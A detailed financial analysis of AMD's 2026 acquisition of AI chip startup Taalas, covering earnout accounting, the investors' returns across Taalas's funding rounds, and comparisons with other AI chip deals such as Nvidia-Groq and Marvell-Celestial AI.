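A promise to pay cash is a liability, but a promise to pay in shares can be a liability or equity. In one example from the accounting firm PwC, a buyer promises 100,000 of its own shares if the acquired company's revenue exceeds $200 million in a year. This promise can be equity because the number of shares is fixed. If the buyer also promises 1,000 shares for each further $2 million of revenue, the whole promise becomes a liability. PwC also treats a promise of a fixed number of shares as a liability if the sellers must beat a competitor's revenue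 to get them.

AMD could therefore promise a fixed number of shares for each of several chips and perhaps keep later changes in the shares' value out of its profit. It could not do this if it promised $700 million worth of shares, because the number of shares would then depend on the share price.

AMD's purchase of ZT Systems shows how much the share price can affect the cost of a contingent payment. AMD had promised up to $300 million in cash and up to 740,961 shares, and it recorded the whole promise as a $361 million liability. Seven months later it settled the liability for $482 million and recorded the $121 million difference as a charge. Most of the charge came from the rise in AMD's share price, which increased the value of the shares from about $76 million when the purchase closed to $188 million when AMD handed them over. The recorded purchase price did not change, even though AMD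 had paid more.

AMD reported the ZT charge under discontinued operations because it was selling ZT's manufacturing business. It plans to keep Taalas, so a similar charge would reduce profit from continuing operations.

### An example with two milestones

Suppose AMD owes $700 million in cash if Taalas reaches a first milestone in two years, and another $700 million if it reaches a second in three years. The chances of reaching them are 60% and 40%, and the discount rate is 8% a year. All these numbers are invented.

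The first contingent payment has an expected value of 60% of $700 million, or $420 million, which is worth about $360 million today. The second has an expected value of $280 million, worth about $222 million today. Together, they would add a $582 million liability to AMD's books at closing. With the upfront payment of $1.5 billion, the purchase price would be about $2.08 billion. AMD would ultimately pay nothing, $700 million or $1.4 billion in contingent payments, none of which equals the recorded liability.

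The estimate depends much more on the assumed probabilities than on the discount rate. Raising both probabilities by 20 percentage points would increase the liability to about $814 million, while raising the discount rate from 8% to 12% would reduce it only to $534 million. Fair value is supposed to reflect what an outside buyer would assume, but there is no market for payments tied to Taalas's chips, so AMD's managers have to estimate it and its auditors have to judge whether the estimate is reasonable. A higher estimate makes later charges less likely but increases the goodwill AMD records now.

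If nothing else changes, the liability for the first milestone grows from $360 million to $420 million over two years because the payment date gets closer. AMD records the $60 million increase as an expense. If Taalas then reaches the milestone, AMD owes the full $700 million and records a further charge of $280 million. The charge is about 10% of the $2.83 billion operating profit that 凤凰网科技 reports for AMD's third quarter of 2026. If Taalas misses the milestone, AMD removes the liability and records a gain of $420 million. With a 60% chance of the charge and a 40% chance of the gain, the two cancel out on average.

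In practice AMD would probably learn of Taalas's progress gradually. If working samples raised the chance of reaching the first milestone to 90% after one year, AMD would record $223 million of the cost in that year and $117 million in the next. Success with the first chip might also make the second milestone more likely. If the chance of the second rose from 40% to 60% when Taalas reached the first, AMD would have to add another $130 million to the liability.

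The table compares the possible results, before tax, with those of the employment example described below.

| Outcome | Added to purchase price at closing | Total effect on later profit | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas reaches both milestones | $582 million | $818 million charge | $1.4 billion |
| Taalas reaches only the first | $582 million | $118 million charge | $700 million |
| Taalas reaches neither | $582 million | $582 million gain | Nothing |
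| Staff stay for four years | Nothing | $1.4 billion charge | $1.4 billion |

AMD reports a charge when Taalas succeeds and a gain when it fails, because failure saves AMD the contingent payments. But the gain can be misleading if the technology has also turned out to be worth much less than AMD thought.

AMD would probably have to write off any Taalas technology it had recorded as a separate asset and then abandoned. It might not have to write off the goodwill, because companies test goodwill for large business units, not for each company they have bought. AMD assigned ZT's goodwill to its Data Center unit and would probably do the same with Taalas's. That unit made an operating profit of $2.88 billion in the third quarter, so it could easily support the extra goodwill even if AMD never sold a hardwired chip.

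### An example with four years' employment

In another hypothetical case, AMD owes the whole $1.4 billion to Taalas's staff, who must stay for four years to receive it. AMD would record the cost evenly over those four years, at $350 million a year, or $87.5 million a quarter. The quarterly amount is about 3% of AMD's operating profit for the third quarter. The recorded purchase price would be only the $1.5 billion upfront payment.

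AMD would still have to estimate how many people will leave. If an engineer due $4 million left after three years and forfeited it, AMD would reverse the $3 million of expense it had recorded by then.

The contract could also require both continued employment and a working chip. AMD would then normally start recording the cost only when it thought the chip would probably work. If it decided this halfway through the four years, it would record $700 million at once for the first two years.

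The accounts differ so much because AMD is treated as buying different things. In the first example, it is paying for a company it owns at closing, so the estimated cost becomes part of an asset. In the second, it is paying for four years of future work, so it has no asset to record.

The distinction is clear for a venture fund, which does no work for AMD after the sale, but less clear for a founder whose knowledge AMD needs to use what it bought. AMD might pay the founder the same amount on the same day under either contract, but only one would increase the reported purchase price of Taalas.

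### AMD's non-GAAP results

Many investors would not notice the difference, because AMD also publishes results that leave out certain costs. These non-GAAP results depart from generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard US rules. In the third quarter, AMD's operating profit was $2.83 billion under GAAP and $3.92 billion non-GAAP. Earnings per share were $1.46 under GAAP and $2.09 non-GAAP.

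AMD's non-GAAP results leave out pay in shares, the gradual write-down of acquired technology, and "acquisition-related and other costs", which include "certain compensation charges". AMD would therefore probably leave out the $350 million a year in the employment example, whether it paid in cash or shares. Its definition of acquisition-related costs doesn't list changes in the value of an earnout, but it covers only what the costs "primarily" include, so AMD may leave out those changes too. The non-GAAP results also leave out discontinued operations, so they didn't include the ZT charge.

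AMD could therefore pay the full $1.4 billion without any of it reducing non-GAAP profit. AMD says the costs it excludes do not reflect its core operating performance. That is a reasonable argument for excluding a change in an earnout's value, which has little to do with how AMD's chips sold that quarter. It is much less convincing for four years of engineers' pay, because AMD would count the revenue from the engineers' chips but not the full cost of employing them.

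### What the next filings should show

AMD's Form 10-K for 2026 should be the first filing to show how the company divided the price of Taalas, because the purchase closed in AMD's fourth quarter, which ends on 26 December. AMD published its 2025 results on 3 February (AMD, 2026), so the new report will probably appear in early February 2027. AMD will probably give Taalas its own paragraph, as it did in an earlier report for Silo AI, which cost far less.

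The first figures may be preliminary. AMD has up to 12 months after closing, until November 2027, to revise them as it learns more about what Taalas was worth at closing. If Taalas reaches a milestone during that time, AMD can't add the cost to the purchase price, because the milestone was reached after closing.

The most useful figure would be the fair value of contingent consideration, the accounting term for contingent payments that are part of the price. For ZT, AMD recorded about 96% of the maximum payment, valuing the shares at their price on the closing date. It clearly expected the sellers to get nearly all of it. If AMD records $1.3 billion of the possible $1.4 billion for Taalas, it is similarly confident. A figure of $300 million would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that AMD expects Taalas to miss most of its milestones or that most of the $1.4 billion counts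 as pay rather than part of the price.

A note on fair value in AMD's financial statements might show how it accounts for the contingent payments. An earnout like this is a Level 3 liability, meaning its value depends on estimates that can't be checked against market prices. If the amount is material, AMD should disclose the main numbers behind its estimate, possibly including the odds of payment and the discount rate. The balance sheet may also indicate when AMD expects to pay, since it should list amounts it expects to pay within a year as current liabilities and the rest as long-term ones.

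If the contingent payments count as compensation, they should appear in AMD's operating expenses and in the table that reconciles its GAAP and non-GAAP results. Acquisition-related and other costs were $40 million in the second quarter of 2026, so an extra $87.5 million a quarter would more than triple them. If AMD pays in shares, the cost would instead appear in stock-based compensation, where it would be harder to see because that line was already $503 million.

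The fourth quarter will be a poor test because it includes less than six weeks of Taalas's costs. In the employment example, those costs would be about $37 million, which could easily be confused with fees for lawyers and bankers (AMD's transaction costs for ZT were $47 million). The report for the first quarter of 2027, due by early May, should include a full quarter of pay and fewer fees. But AMD may also have similar costs from World Labs, a much larger purchase, and could report both companies' costs in the same lines.

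## Who funded Taalas and what the sale returns to them

Investors put about $219 million into Taalas before AMD bought it. The upfront payment of $1.5 billion is 6.8 times that amount, and the maximum price of $2.9 billion is 13.2 times. The investors' returns are much lower than these ratios because founders and employees also owned part of the company.

### The three funding rounds

Taalas raised $12 million in September 2023 and $38 million in February 2024, according to BetaKit's *Tenstorrent founder reveals new AI chip startup Taalas*, which took the split from the news site The Information. Taalas announced both rounds together in March 2024. Quiet Capital, an American venture capital firm, and Pierre Lamond, a veteran chip investor, led them. Lead investors usually negotiate the price and terms for the others. Gunderson Dettmer, the law firm that represented Quiet Capital, also calls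 it a co-leader in *Quiet Capital Co-leads $50M Series A of AI Silicon Chip Innovator Taalas* (2024).

Lamond had worked at the early American chipmakers Fairchild and National Semiconductor, according to Design & Reuse's *Taalas emerges from stealth with $50 million in funding*. *Toronto’s Taalas raises US$169M for faster AI chips* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he was later a partner at the venture firms Sequoia Capital, Khosla Ventures and Eclipse Ventures. He invested in Taalas independently but was also an adviser to Eclipse, which had backed the founders' previous company, Tenstorrent.

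The third and largest round, of $169 million, came on 19 February 2026, the day Taalas unveiled HC1. Reuters reporter Cherney lists Quiet Capital, Fidelity and Lamond among the company's investors but names no leader for this round. Fidelity, a large American fund manager, seems to have joined in this round, because the share marketplace Forge lists it as an investor in 2026 but not in 2024. The amount each investor contributed is not public.

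The early investors waited longer than they had expected. In March 2024 Taalas planned to finish designing its first language-model chip in the third quarter of that year and supply early customers in the first quarter of 2025. It unveiled HC1 about a year after the planned delivery date.

Taalas had spent $30 million by February 2026, or roughly $1 million a month since it started. Its spending between then and the close of the sale is not public, but even at $5 million a month, it would have spent another $45 million and had about $144 million left. AMD may therefore have bought a company that still held most of the cash it had raised.

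### What the investors paid for their shares

Taalas did not announce a valuation with any of these rounds, but Forge estimates them from incorporation documents, which list a company's classes of shares and their prices. Forge's *Taalas stock* values the company at about $161 million after the 2024 round and $750 million after the February 2026 round. Both figures are post-money, so they include the money just invested. At $750 million, the investors who put in $169 million would own 22.5% of Taalas.

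The valuation rose more than fourfold in two years. Taalas had a working chip by February, and Cherney notes that Nvidia's $20 billion deal to license technology from Groq, a few weeks earlier, had revived interest in startups making inference chips. AMD's upfront payment was twice the February valuation, and the maximum price is nearly four times that valuation.

Forge's figures are only a rough guide. Its total of $51 million for the first two rounds is close to the $50 million that Taalas announced, but it counts $124 million of funding overall instead of $219 million. Almost all of the missing money belongs to the February round, perhaps because some investors agreed to pay later or Taalas issued shares under documents that Forge did not have. Forge's *Taalas IPO* also wrongly states that Taalas became a public company when AMD bought it.

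Investors in the same round paid different prices. Forge dates all the early shares to March 2024 but gives two prices, $19.12 and $8.70. Taalas sold $11.3 million of shares at the lower price, which is close to the $12 million it raised in September 2023, so those shares probably went to the first investors. Startups often take investors' money before setting a share price and later give them a discount. For the February 2026 round, Forge records $62.8 million of shares at $54.91 and $10 million at $94.51.

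Forge doesn't give the total number of shares, but dividing Taalas's valuation by a share price gives an estimate. Using $54.91, the price of most of the shares Forge records for February, gives about 13.7 million shares, while using $94.51 gives 7.9 million. The same method gives 8.4 million for 2024, using the $19.12 price. Taalas sold more shares after that, so the total is unlikely to have fallen, and 13.7 million is the more plausible figure.

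### The investors' share of the price

An investor's multiple is the money received divided by the money put in. For all the investors together, the formula is:

multiple = ownership share × (upfront payment + contingent money paid to shareholders) ÷ money invested

The investors' ownership share of Taalas is not public. If they owned 50%, they would receive $750 million of the upfront payment, or 3.4 times the $219 million they invested. If AMD later paid the full $1.4 billion to shareholders, the investors' total would rise to $1.45 billion, or 6.6 times their investment. If they owned 40%, they would receive 2.7 times their investment upfront and at most 5.3 times in total.

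Forge's figures suggest a result between the two. Investors in the first two rounds held about 3.4 million shares, or 25% of the estimated total after February. The February investors' 22.5% brings the combined share to about 47%, which would return 3.2 times the investors' money upfront and at most 6.2 times in total.

The founders, employees and any other holders would receive about $790 million upfront for the other 53%. But the estimated share total may include options that Taalas set aside for future employees and never granted. These normally disappear in a sale, so the holders of the remaining shares receive more for each one. If the ungranted options made up a tenth of the total, the investors' stake would rise from 47% to 52%.

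The maximum multiple would be lower if AMD reserved some of the contingent money for employees who stay. If it reserved 40%, shareholders could collect at most $840 million of the $1.4 billion, and investors who owned half the company would get at most 5.3 times their money. If it reserved all of it, those investors would get only the upfront 3.4 times.

A full payout would also be unusual. SRS Acquiom found that sellers collect 21 cents on the dollar on average. At that rate, investors with 50% would get back about 4.1 times their money.

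A venture fund's backers receive less than the fund does, because the venture firm typically keeps about 20% of the fund's profit and also charges an annual fee. If a fund put $10 million into Taalas and got back $34 million, the firm might keep $4.8 million of the $24 million profit. The backers would then receive $29.2 million, or 2.9 times their money, before the annual fee. Lamond would not pay this share of the profit on money he invested directly.

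### Early and late investors

The average combines very different returns for the early investors and those who invested in February. If the February round bought 20% of the company, a fairly typical share for one round, its investors would receive $300 million upfront for their $169 million, or 1.8 times their investment in about nine months. They would receive at most $580 million in total, or 3.4 times their investment. At the 22.5% stake that Forge's valuation implies, they would receive $338 million upfront and at most $653 million in total.

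The investors in the first two rounds do much better. They put in $51 million and, on the same estimates, get back about $370 million upfront (7.3 times their investment) and at most $715 million in total (14 times).

The table divides the price equally among 13.7 million shares, which gives about $110 a share upfront and at most $212 including the contingent payments. This assumes that Taalas issued no more shares after February and that all the contingent money goes to shareholders.

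| Shares | Price paid per share | Money recorded by Forge | Upfront multiple | Maximum multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two rounds, lower price | $8.70 | $11.3 million | 12.6 | 24.4 |
| First two rounds, higher price | $19.12 | $39.6 million | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| February 2026, lower price | $54.91 | $62.8 million | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| February 2026, higher price | $94.51 | $10 million | 1.2 | 2.2 |

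If Taalas had only 7.9 million shares, every multiple in the table would be about 70% higher. The ratios between the rows would stay the same, because they depend only on the price each investor paid per share.

The early investors took much more risk for their higher multiples. They bought shares when Taalas had no chip, and most startups at that stage never sell for close to $1.5 billion. The February investors could already see HC1 running, though HC2 was still a risk. Those who paid $94.51 have made only about 16% so far, so most of their possible profit depends on the contingent payments.

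Doubling money in nine months is a return of about 150% a year, compared with about 90% a year for the investors who paid $19.12 and received 5.7 times their money after almost three years. Venture funds report both the multiple and the annual rate, but the annual rate can make a short investment look better than it was. An investor who doubles $10 million in nine months has made only $10 million, and has to find another investment for the money.

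The February investors might have done slightly better so far by buying AMD's shares. Fidelity's *Consolidated Quarterly Holdings Report* (2026) values AMD's shares at about $200 at the end of February, and they closed at $466.84 on 2 November, about 2.3 times as much. To match that, investors who bought at Forge's $750 million valuation would need AMD to pay shareholders about $250 million of the contingent money, or 18% of the maximum. They would also have to wait for that money, whereas they could have sold AMD's shares on any trading day. Nobody knew in February that AMD's shares would more than double, and the Taalas investors may eventually do much better.

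The comparison also isn't final, because the eventual multiple depends on when the investors sell any AMD shares they received.

### Liquidation preferences

These estimates assume that the investors and all other shareholders split the price in proportion to their shares. Investors in startups usually have another option, because they normally buy preferred shares with a liquidation preference, which is the right to get a set sum back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Without this right, a founder could profit from a sale in which the investors lost money.

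Forge lists every class of investors' shares in Taalas as ranking equally and having a one-times, non-participating preference. Investors can either get back what they paid (one-times) or convert to ordinary shares, which divide whatever is left, but they can't do both (non-participating).

The February investors could therefore take back their $169 million or convert and share in the $1.5 billion. They do better by converting if they own more than about 11.3% of the company, because 11.3% of $1.5 billion is $169 million. With a 20% stake they would receive $300 million, so the preference would not affect their return.

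The choice between converting their shares and taking their money back is closest for investors who paid $94.51 a share. They too should convert if the upfront payment comes to $110 a share, but they would have preferred their money back if the total upfront payment had been less than about $1.3 billion. The early investors paid so much less per share that they would convert even at a far lower sale price.

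The preference would have mattered if Taalas had sold for a low price. If AMD had paid only $500 million, with no contingent payment, the February investors' 20% would have been worth $100 million, so they would have taken back their $169 million instead. Everyone else would have shared the remaining $331 million. A founder with 10% of the company would have received about $41 million instead of $50 million.

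Stronger terms would have raised the February investors' payout even in the actual sale. With a two-times preference, they could have claimed $338 million, more than the $300 million they would get by converting. With a participating preference, they would have taken their $169 million first and then 20% of the remaining $1.33 billion, for a total of about $435 million, or 2.6 times their money. The extra $135 million would have come from the founders, employees and early investors.

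Contingent payments can make the choice harder because investors may have to decide whether to convert before they know the final price. Startups' charters often solve this by dividing the upfront payment as if it were the whole price, then recalculating if more money arrives. Taalas's investors probably don't have this problem, since converting appears to pay better on the upfront payment alone.

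### What the investors have disclosed

None of the investors appears to have disclosed a return from the sale, and private venture firms rarely do. The amounts they received are not public, nor is the contract's split of any contingent payments between investors and staff.

Fidelity has disclosed a little more because its mutual funds have to publish their holdings. Its Growth Company K6 Fund, which has about $23 billion in assets, held 508,939 Taalas warrants on 28 February 2026. A warrant gives its owner the right to buy shares at a set price. Fidelity valued them at $615,816, or about $1.21 each. The fund also owned $64.6 million of AMD shares, so it had an interest on both sides of the sale.

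The warrants' value after the sale depends on terms that Fidelity does not list. If a warrant let the fund buy one share for $50, it would be worth about $60 at the estimated upfront price of $110 a share. If the exercise price were $120, the warrant would be worth exercising only if AMD paid enough of the contingent money to bring the total above $120 a share. The warrants' low value in February suggests that the exercise price was high, each warrant covered only a fraction of a share, or the fund could exercise them only under certain conditions.

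Fidelity's later reports may show how much of the contingent money it expects the sellers to collect. Its February report lists "rights" in Scorpion Therapeutics, a private drug developer that Eli Lilly agreed to buy in 2025, at about 82 cents each. Funds often use this label for money that a buyer may still owe them. If Fidelity's funds are entitled to contingent payments from AMD, they may list rights in Taalas in the same way. AMD could owe at most about $102 a share, based on the estimated share count. If Fidelity valued the right to one share's payment at $40, that would suggest it expected the sellers to collect somewhat more than 40% of the money, because a later payment is worth less today.

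## How the terms compare with other AI chip deals

About 48% of the maximum price for Taalas is contingent, a far larger share than AMD has reported for its other recent purchases. The chip company Marvell agreed to a share close to that in a similar purchase eight months earlier. Nvidia paid much more for Groq's technology and apparently made none of the price depend on results.

### AMD's other purchases

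AMD agreed in August 2024 to buy ZT Systems for $3.375 billion in cash and 8,335,849 AMD shares at closing, plus a contingent payment of up to $300 million in cash and 740,961 shares. AMD put the total at $4.9 billion, which implies a value of about $135 per share. The contingent payment accounted for $400 million of that total, or 8.2%.

AMD's share price had fallen to $103.22 when the purchase closed, so the contingent part was worth at most $376 million of the $4.42 billion total, or 8.5%.

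In its annual report, AMD doesn't name the conditions the sellers met, but it reports the change in the payment's value alongside the results of ZT's manufacturing business. The conditions therefore probably concerned that business and not the design engineers AMD kept.

The $482 million that the sellers collected was more than the announced maximum, but less than the value of the shares they received at closing. If the sellers kept all of those shares, their value rose from $860 million to about $3.9 billion by 2 November 2026.

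ZT was also much easier to value than Taalas. In its provisional accounts, AMD assigned $1.5 billion of the purchase price to cash that ZT already held, about $2.7 billion to the manufacturing business net of its liabilities, and only about $165 million to everything else, including the design team. Taalas had cash too, but most of its price must be for technology and people.

When AMD sold ZT's manufacturing business to Sanmina, it agreed to make a larger share of the price contingent than it had when buying ZT. Up to $450 million of the $3 billion price, or 15%, depends on conditions that run through 2028. AMD recorded $332 million of this as an asset, so it must have thought it would probably collect at least that much.

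AMD bought Silo AI for $665 million in cash and has reported no earnout for the deal. The closest equivalent was deferred cash compensation, which AMD left out of the recorded purchase price. Such pay usually goes to staff who stay. If it made up the whole $112 million gap between the announced and recorded prices, it was about 17% of the deal.

AMD had good reason to want Silo AI's staff to stay. It recorded $577 million of goodwill, which it attributed to the workforce, and valued the laboratory's identifiable intangible assets, a category that includes technology and customer relationships, at only $19 million.

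AMD's purchase of World Labs was much larger, at $8.2 billion, and AMD paid for it entirely in shares. Deutscher's *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B* (2026) reports that AMD had invested in the company seven months earlier, in a $1 billion funding round at a valuation of $5 billion. Nvidia also invested in that round, so it presumably received AMD shares in the sale. On 17 November, the day AMD announced that it had completed the Taalas deal, Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) reported that the World Labs purchase had closed.

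Neither report mentions a contingent payment or a requirement that anyone stay. That is weak evidence that the World Labs deal had neither, since AMD didn't mention the earnout when it announced the Taalas deal. World Labs co-founder Fei-Fei Li became AMD's chief scientist and reports directly to Su. Buyers often make a founder in that position earn some of the shares over several years, and AMD may have done so here.

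Payment in shares exposes the sellers to some risk, but it ties their returns less closely to their own company's results than an earnout does. World Labs' owners received roughly 1% of AMD. If World Labs' research adds $1 billion to AMD's value, they will gain about $11 million between them. Sales of AMD's existing chips will affect their wealth far more than anything World Labs produces.

### Nvidia's licence from Groq

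In December 2025 Nvidia paid to license Groq's technology and build its chip design into future products, instead of buying the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025). The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can offer the same technology to others. Groq remains independent, but its chief executive, its president and about 90% of its employees were to join Nvidia, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Axios suggests that the companies chose this structure to avoid antitrust trouble.

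Groq's shareholders kept their shares, but most were also to be paid as if Nvidia had bought the company for $20 billion. Axios reported that they would get about 85% upfront, 10% in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of that year. The payments do not appear to depend on how well the technology works.

Groq's staff had different terms. Employees who moved to Nvidia were to get cash for their vested shares (those they had already earned) and Nvidia stock, to be earned over time, for their unvested shares. About 50 people were to receive their entire packages in cash right away. Employees who stayed at Groq would also be paid for their vested shares and get a financial interest in the continuing company. Startups normally give nothing to employees who leave within a year, but Groq's newest employees were to be exempt from that rule.

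Nvidia's accounts show a total below $20 billion for the Groq licence. Nvidia paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Much of the remaining $3 billion is probably stock that former Groq employees still have to earn, which would count as pay. Nvidia recorded $14.4 billion of goodwill and only $2.5 billion of developed technology. A company records goodwill only when it acquires a business, so Nvidia accounted for the licence as an acquisition.

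The $4 billion is a delayed payment, not an earnout. Nvidia listed the debt at $3.921 billion in January 2026 and $3.957 billion in April. The $36 million increase matches interest of about 3.7% a year, whereas the value of an earnout would also have changed with the chances of meeting its targets.

Nvidia bears almost all the risk that Groq's technology will disappoint. It owes the full $17 billion even if it never sells a successful product based on the design, and Groq's shareholders also keep whatever the remaining company is worth. Taalas's sellers could lose up to $1.4 billion if the conditions for the contingent payments aren't met. AMD took less of the risk, but in return it had to take over the whole company, including any liabilities. It also got control of the technology, which Nvidia's non-exclusive licence doesn't provide.

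A licence can share the risk if the buyer pays a royalty on each chip it sells. There is no sign in the reports that Nvidia agreed to such a royalty.

The terms may differ because Groq already had chips in commercial use, so Nvidia had less reason to make payment depend on a future one. Nvidia's greater wealth seems a weaker explanation, because the two deals were similar in size relative to the buyers' sales. The $17 billion was about 8% of Nvidia's revenue for the year, and the maximum price for Taalas is about 8% of AMD's revenue for 2025.

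### A similar earnout at Marvell

The closest match to the Taalas deal is Marvell's purchase of Celestial AI, a startup that uses light instead of electrical signals to connect AI chips. Marvell announced in December 2025 that it would pay $3.25 billion upfront, in $1 billion of cash and about 27.2 million Marvell shares. It promised up to 27.2 million more shares, worth $2.25 billion at the time, if Celestial AI's revenue was high enough. The contingent part was 41% of the maximum price.

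Unlike AMD, Marvell published the conditions. The sellers get one-third of the contingent shares if Celestial AI's cumulative revenue reaches $500 million by the end of Marvell's 2029 financial year, around the start of February 2029, and all of the shares if it exceeds $2 billion by then.

Marvell's sales forecast gives a sense of how hard these targets are to reach. The company expected meaningful revenue to begin in the second half of 2027, reach an annual rate of $500 million around the end of that year, and double to $1 billion a year later. If sales grow steadily between those points, cumulative revenue would be roughly $1 billion by the deadline, which is twice the first target but half of what the sellers need for the full payment. The forecast therefore implied that Marvell would pay part of the earnout, and that the sellers would receive the full amount only if sales were much higher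 than expected.

The purchase closed on 2 February 2026. In the quarter that ended on 2 May, Marvell recorded a charge of $331.8 million because the fair value of the earnout had risen. Its net income for the quarter was $34.5 million, or $718 million on a non-GAAP basis, which excludes the charge and several other costs.

The charge could reflect better prospects for Celestial AI, a higher Marvell share price, or both. Every $10 rise in the share price adds $272 million to Marvell's maximum payout.

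### The terms side by side

| Target and buyer | Total price | Form of payment | Contingent share | Stage of the target's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas (AMD) | Up to $2.9 billion | Cash and stock | 48% | Demonstration chip |
| Celestial AI (Marvell) | Up to $5.5 billion | Cash and stock | 41% | Customers planning to use it, but no meaningful revenue expected until late 2027 |
| ZT Systems (AMD) | Up to $4.9 billion | Cash and stock | 8% | Established server business |
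| World Labs (AMD) | $8.2 billion | Stock | None reported | AI models from a company founded in 2024 |
| Silo AI (AMD) | $665 million | Cash | None reported, but some deferred pay | Working AI laboratory |
| Groq licence (Nvidia) | About $20 billion | Mostly cash, with Nvidia stock for some staff | None reported | Chips in commercial use |

These six deals show that a contingent share of nearly half is not unheard of and that AMD has no standard formula. But the companies differ in too many ways for six deals to show what causes a large earnout. ZT Systems was more established than Taalas, but it was also a different kind of business, and AMD planned to sell most of it. World Labs develops models, not chips. The deals are also prominent and may not be typical of the many smaller ones that buyers never describe in detail.

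### Two readings of the Taalas terms

The large earnout may mean that AMD doubted whether Taalas could turn its demonstration into a useful product. Taalas and Celestial AI, the two companies in the table with large earnouts, had not yet earned significant revenue from their hardware. Auris Health was also still developing one of its main robots. ZT Systems and Groq had proven products, and their sellers got most or all of the money without meeting further targets.

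World Labs doesn't fit this pattern well. It was only about two years old, yet AMD apparently paid $8.2 billion for it without an earnout. One possible reason is that AMD was already an investor and knew the company. Another is that an earnout depends on a result both sides can measure. AMD wants World Labs' researchers to help it understand where AI models are heading, and a milestone for that would be much harder to write than one for a chip.

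AMD may instead have paid a full price upfront and offered more for success. The upfront payment was twice Forge's February valuation of Taalas, whereas AMD paid about 1.6 times World Labs' last valuation. The Groq deal was worth nearly three times Groq's valuation in its last funding round, but Taalas's sellers will receive an even higher multiple if they collect every contingent payment. Even allowing for errors in Forge's estimate, AMD does not seem to have simply made half of an ordinary price contingent.

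In Marvell's earnout for Celestial AI, the first target protected Marvell if Celestial AI failed to sell much, and the last one rewarded the sellers for exceeding Marvell's own forecast. AMD could likewise have set an easy milestone for a working HC2 chip and a hard one for large sales.

AMD may also have wanted to keep the team, as it did at Silo AI. If so, the 48% isn't quite comparable with Marvell's 41%, which depends on revenue and goes to Celestial AI's shareholders. A payment to engineers for staying would be more like the Nvidia stock that Groq's former employees have to earn, which the table doesn't count as contingent. If $600 million of the $1.4 billion were for retention, only $800 million, or about 28% of the maximum price, would depend on results.
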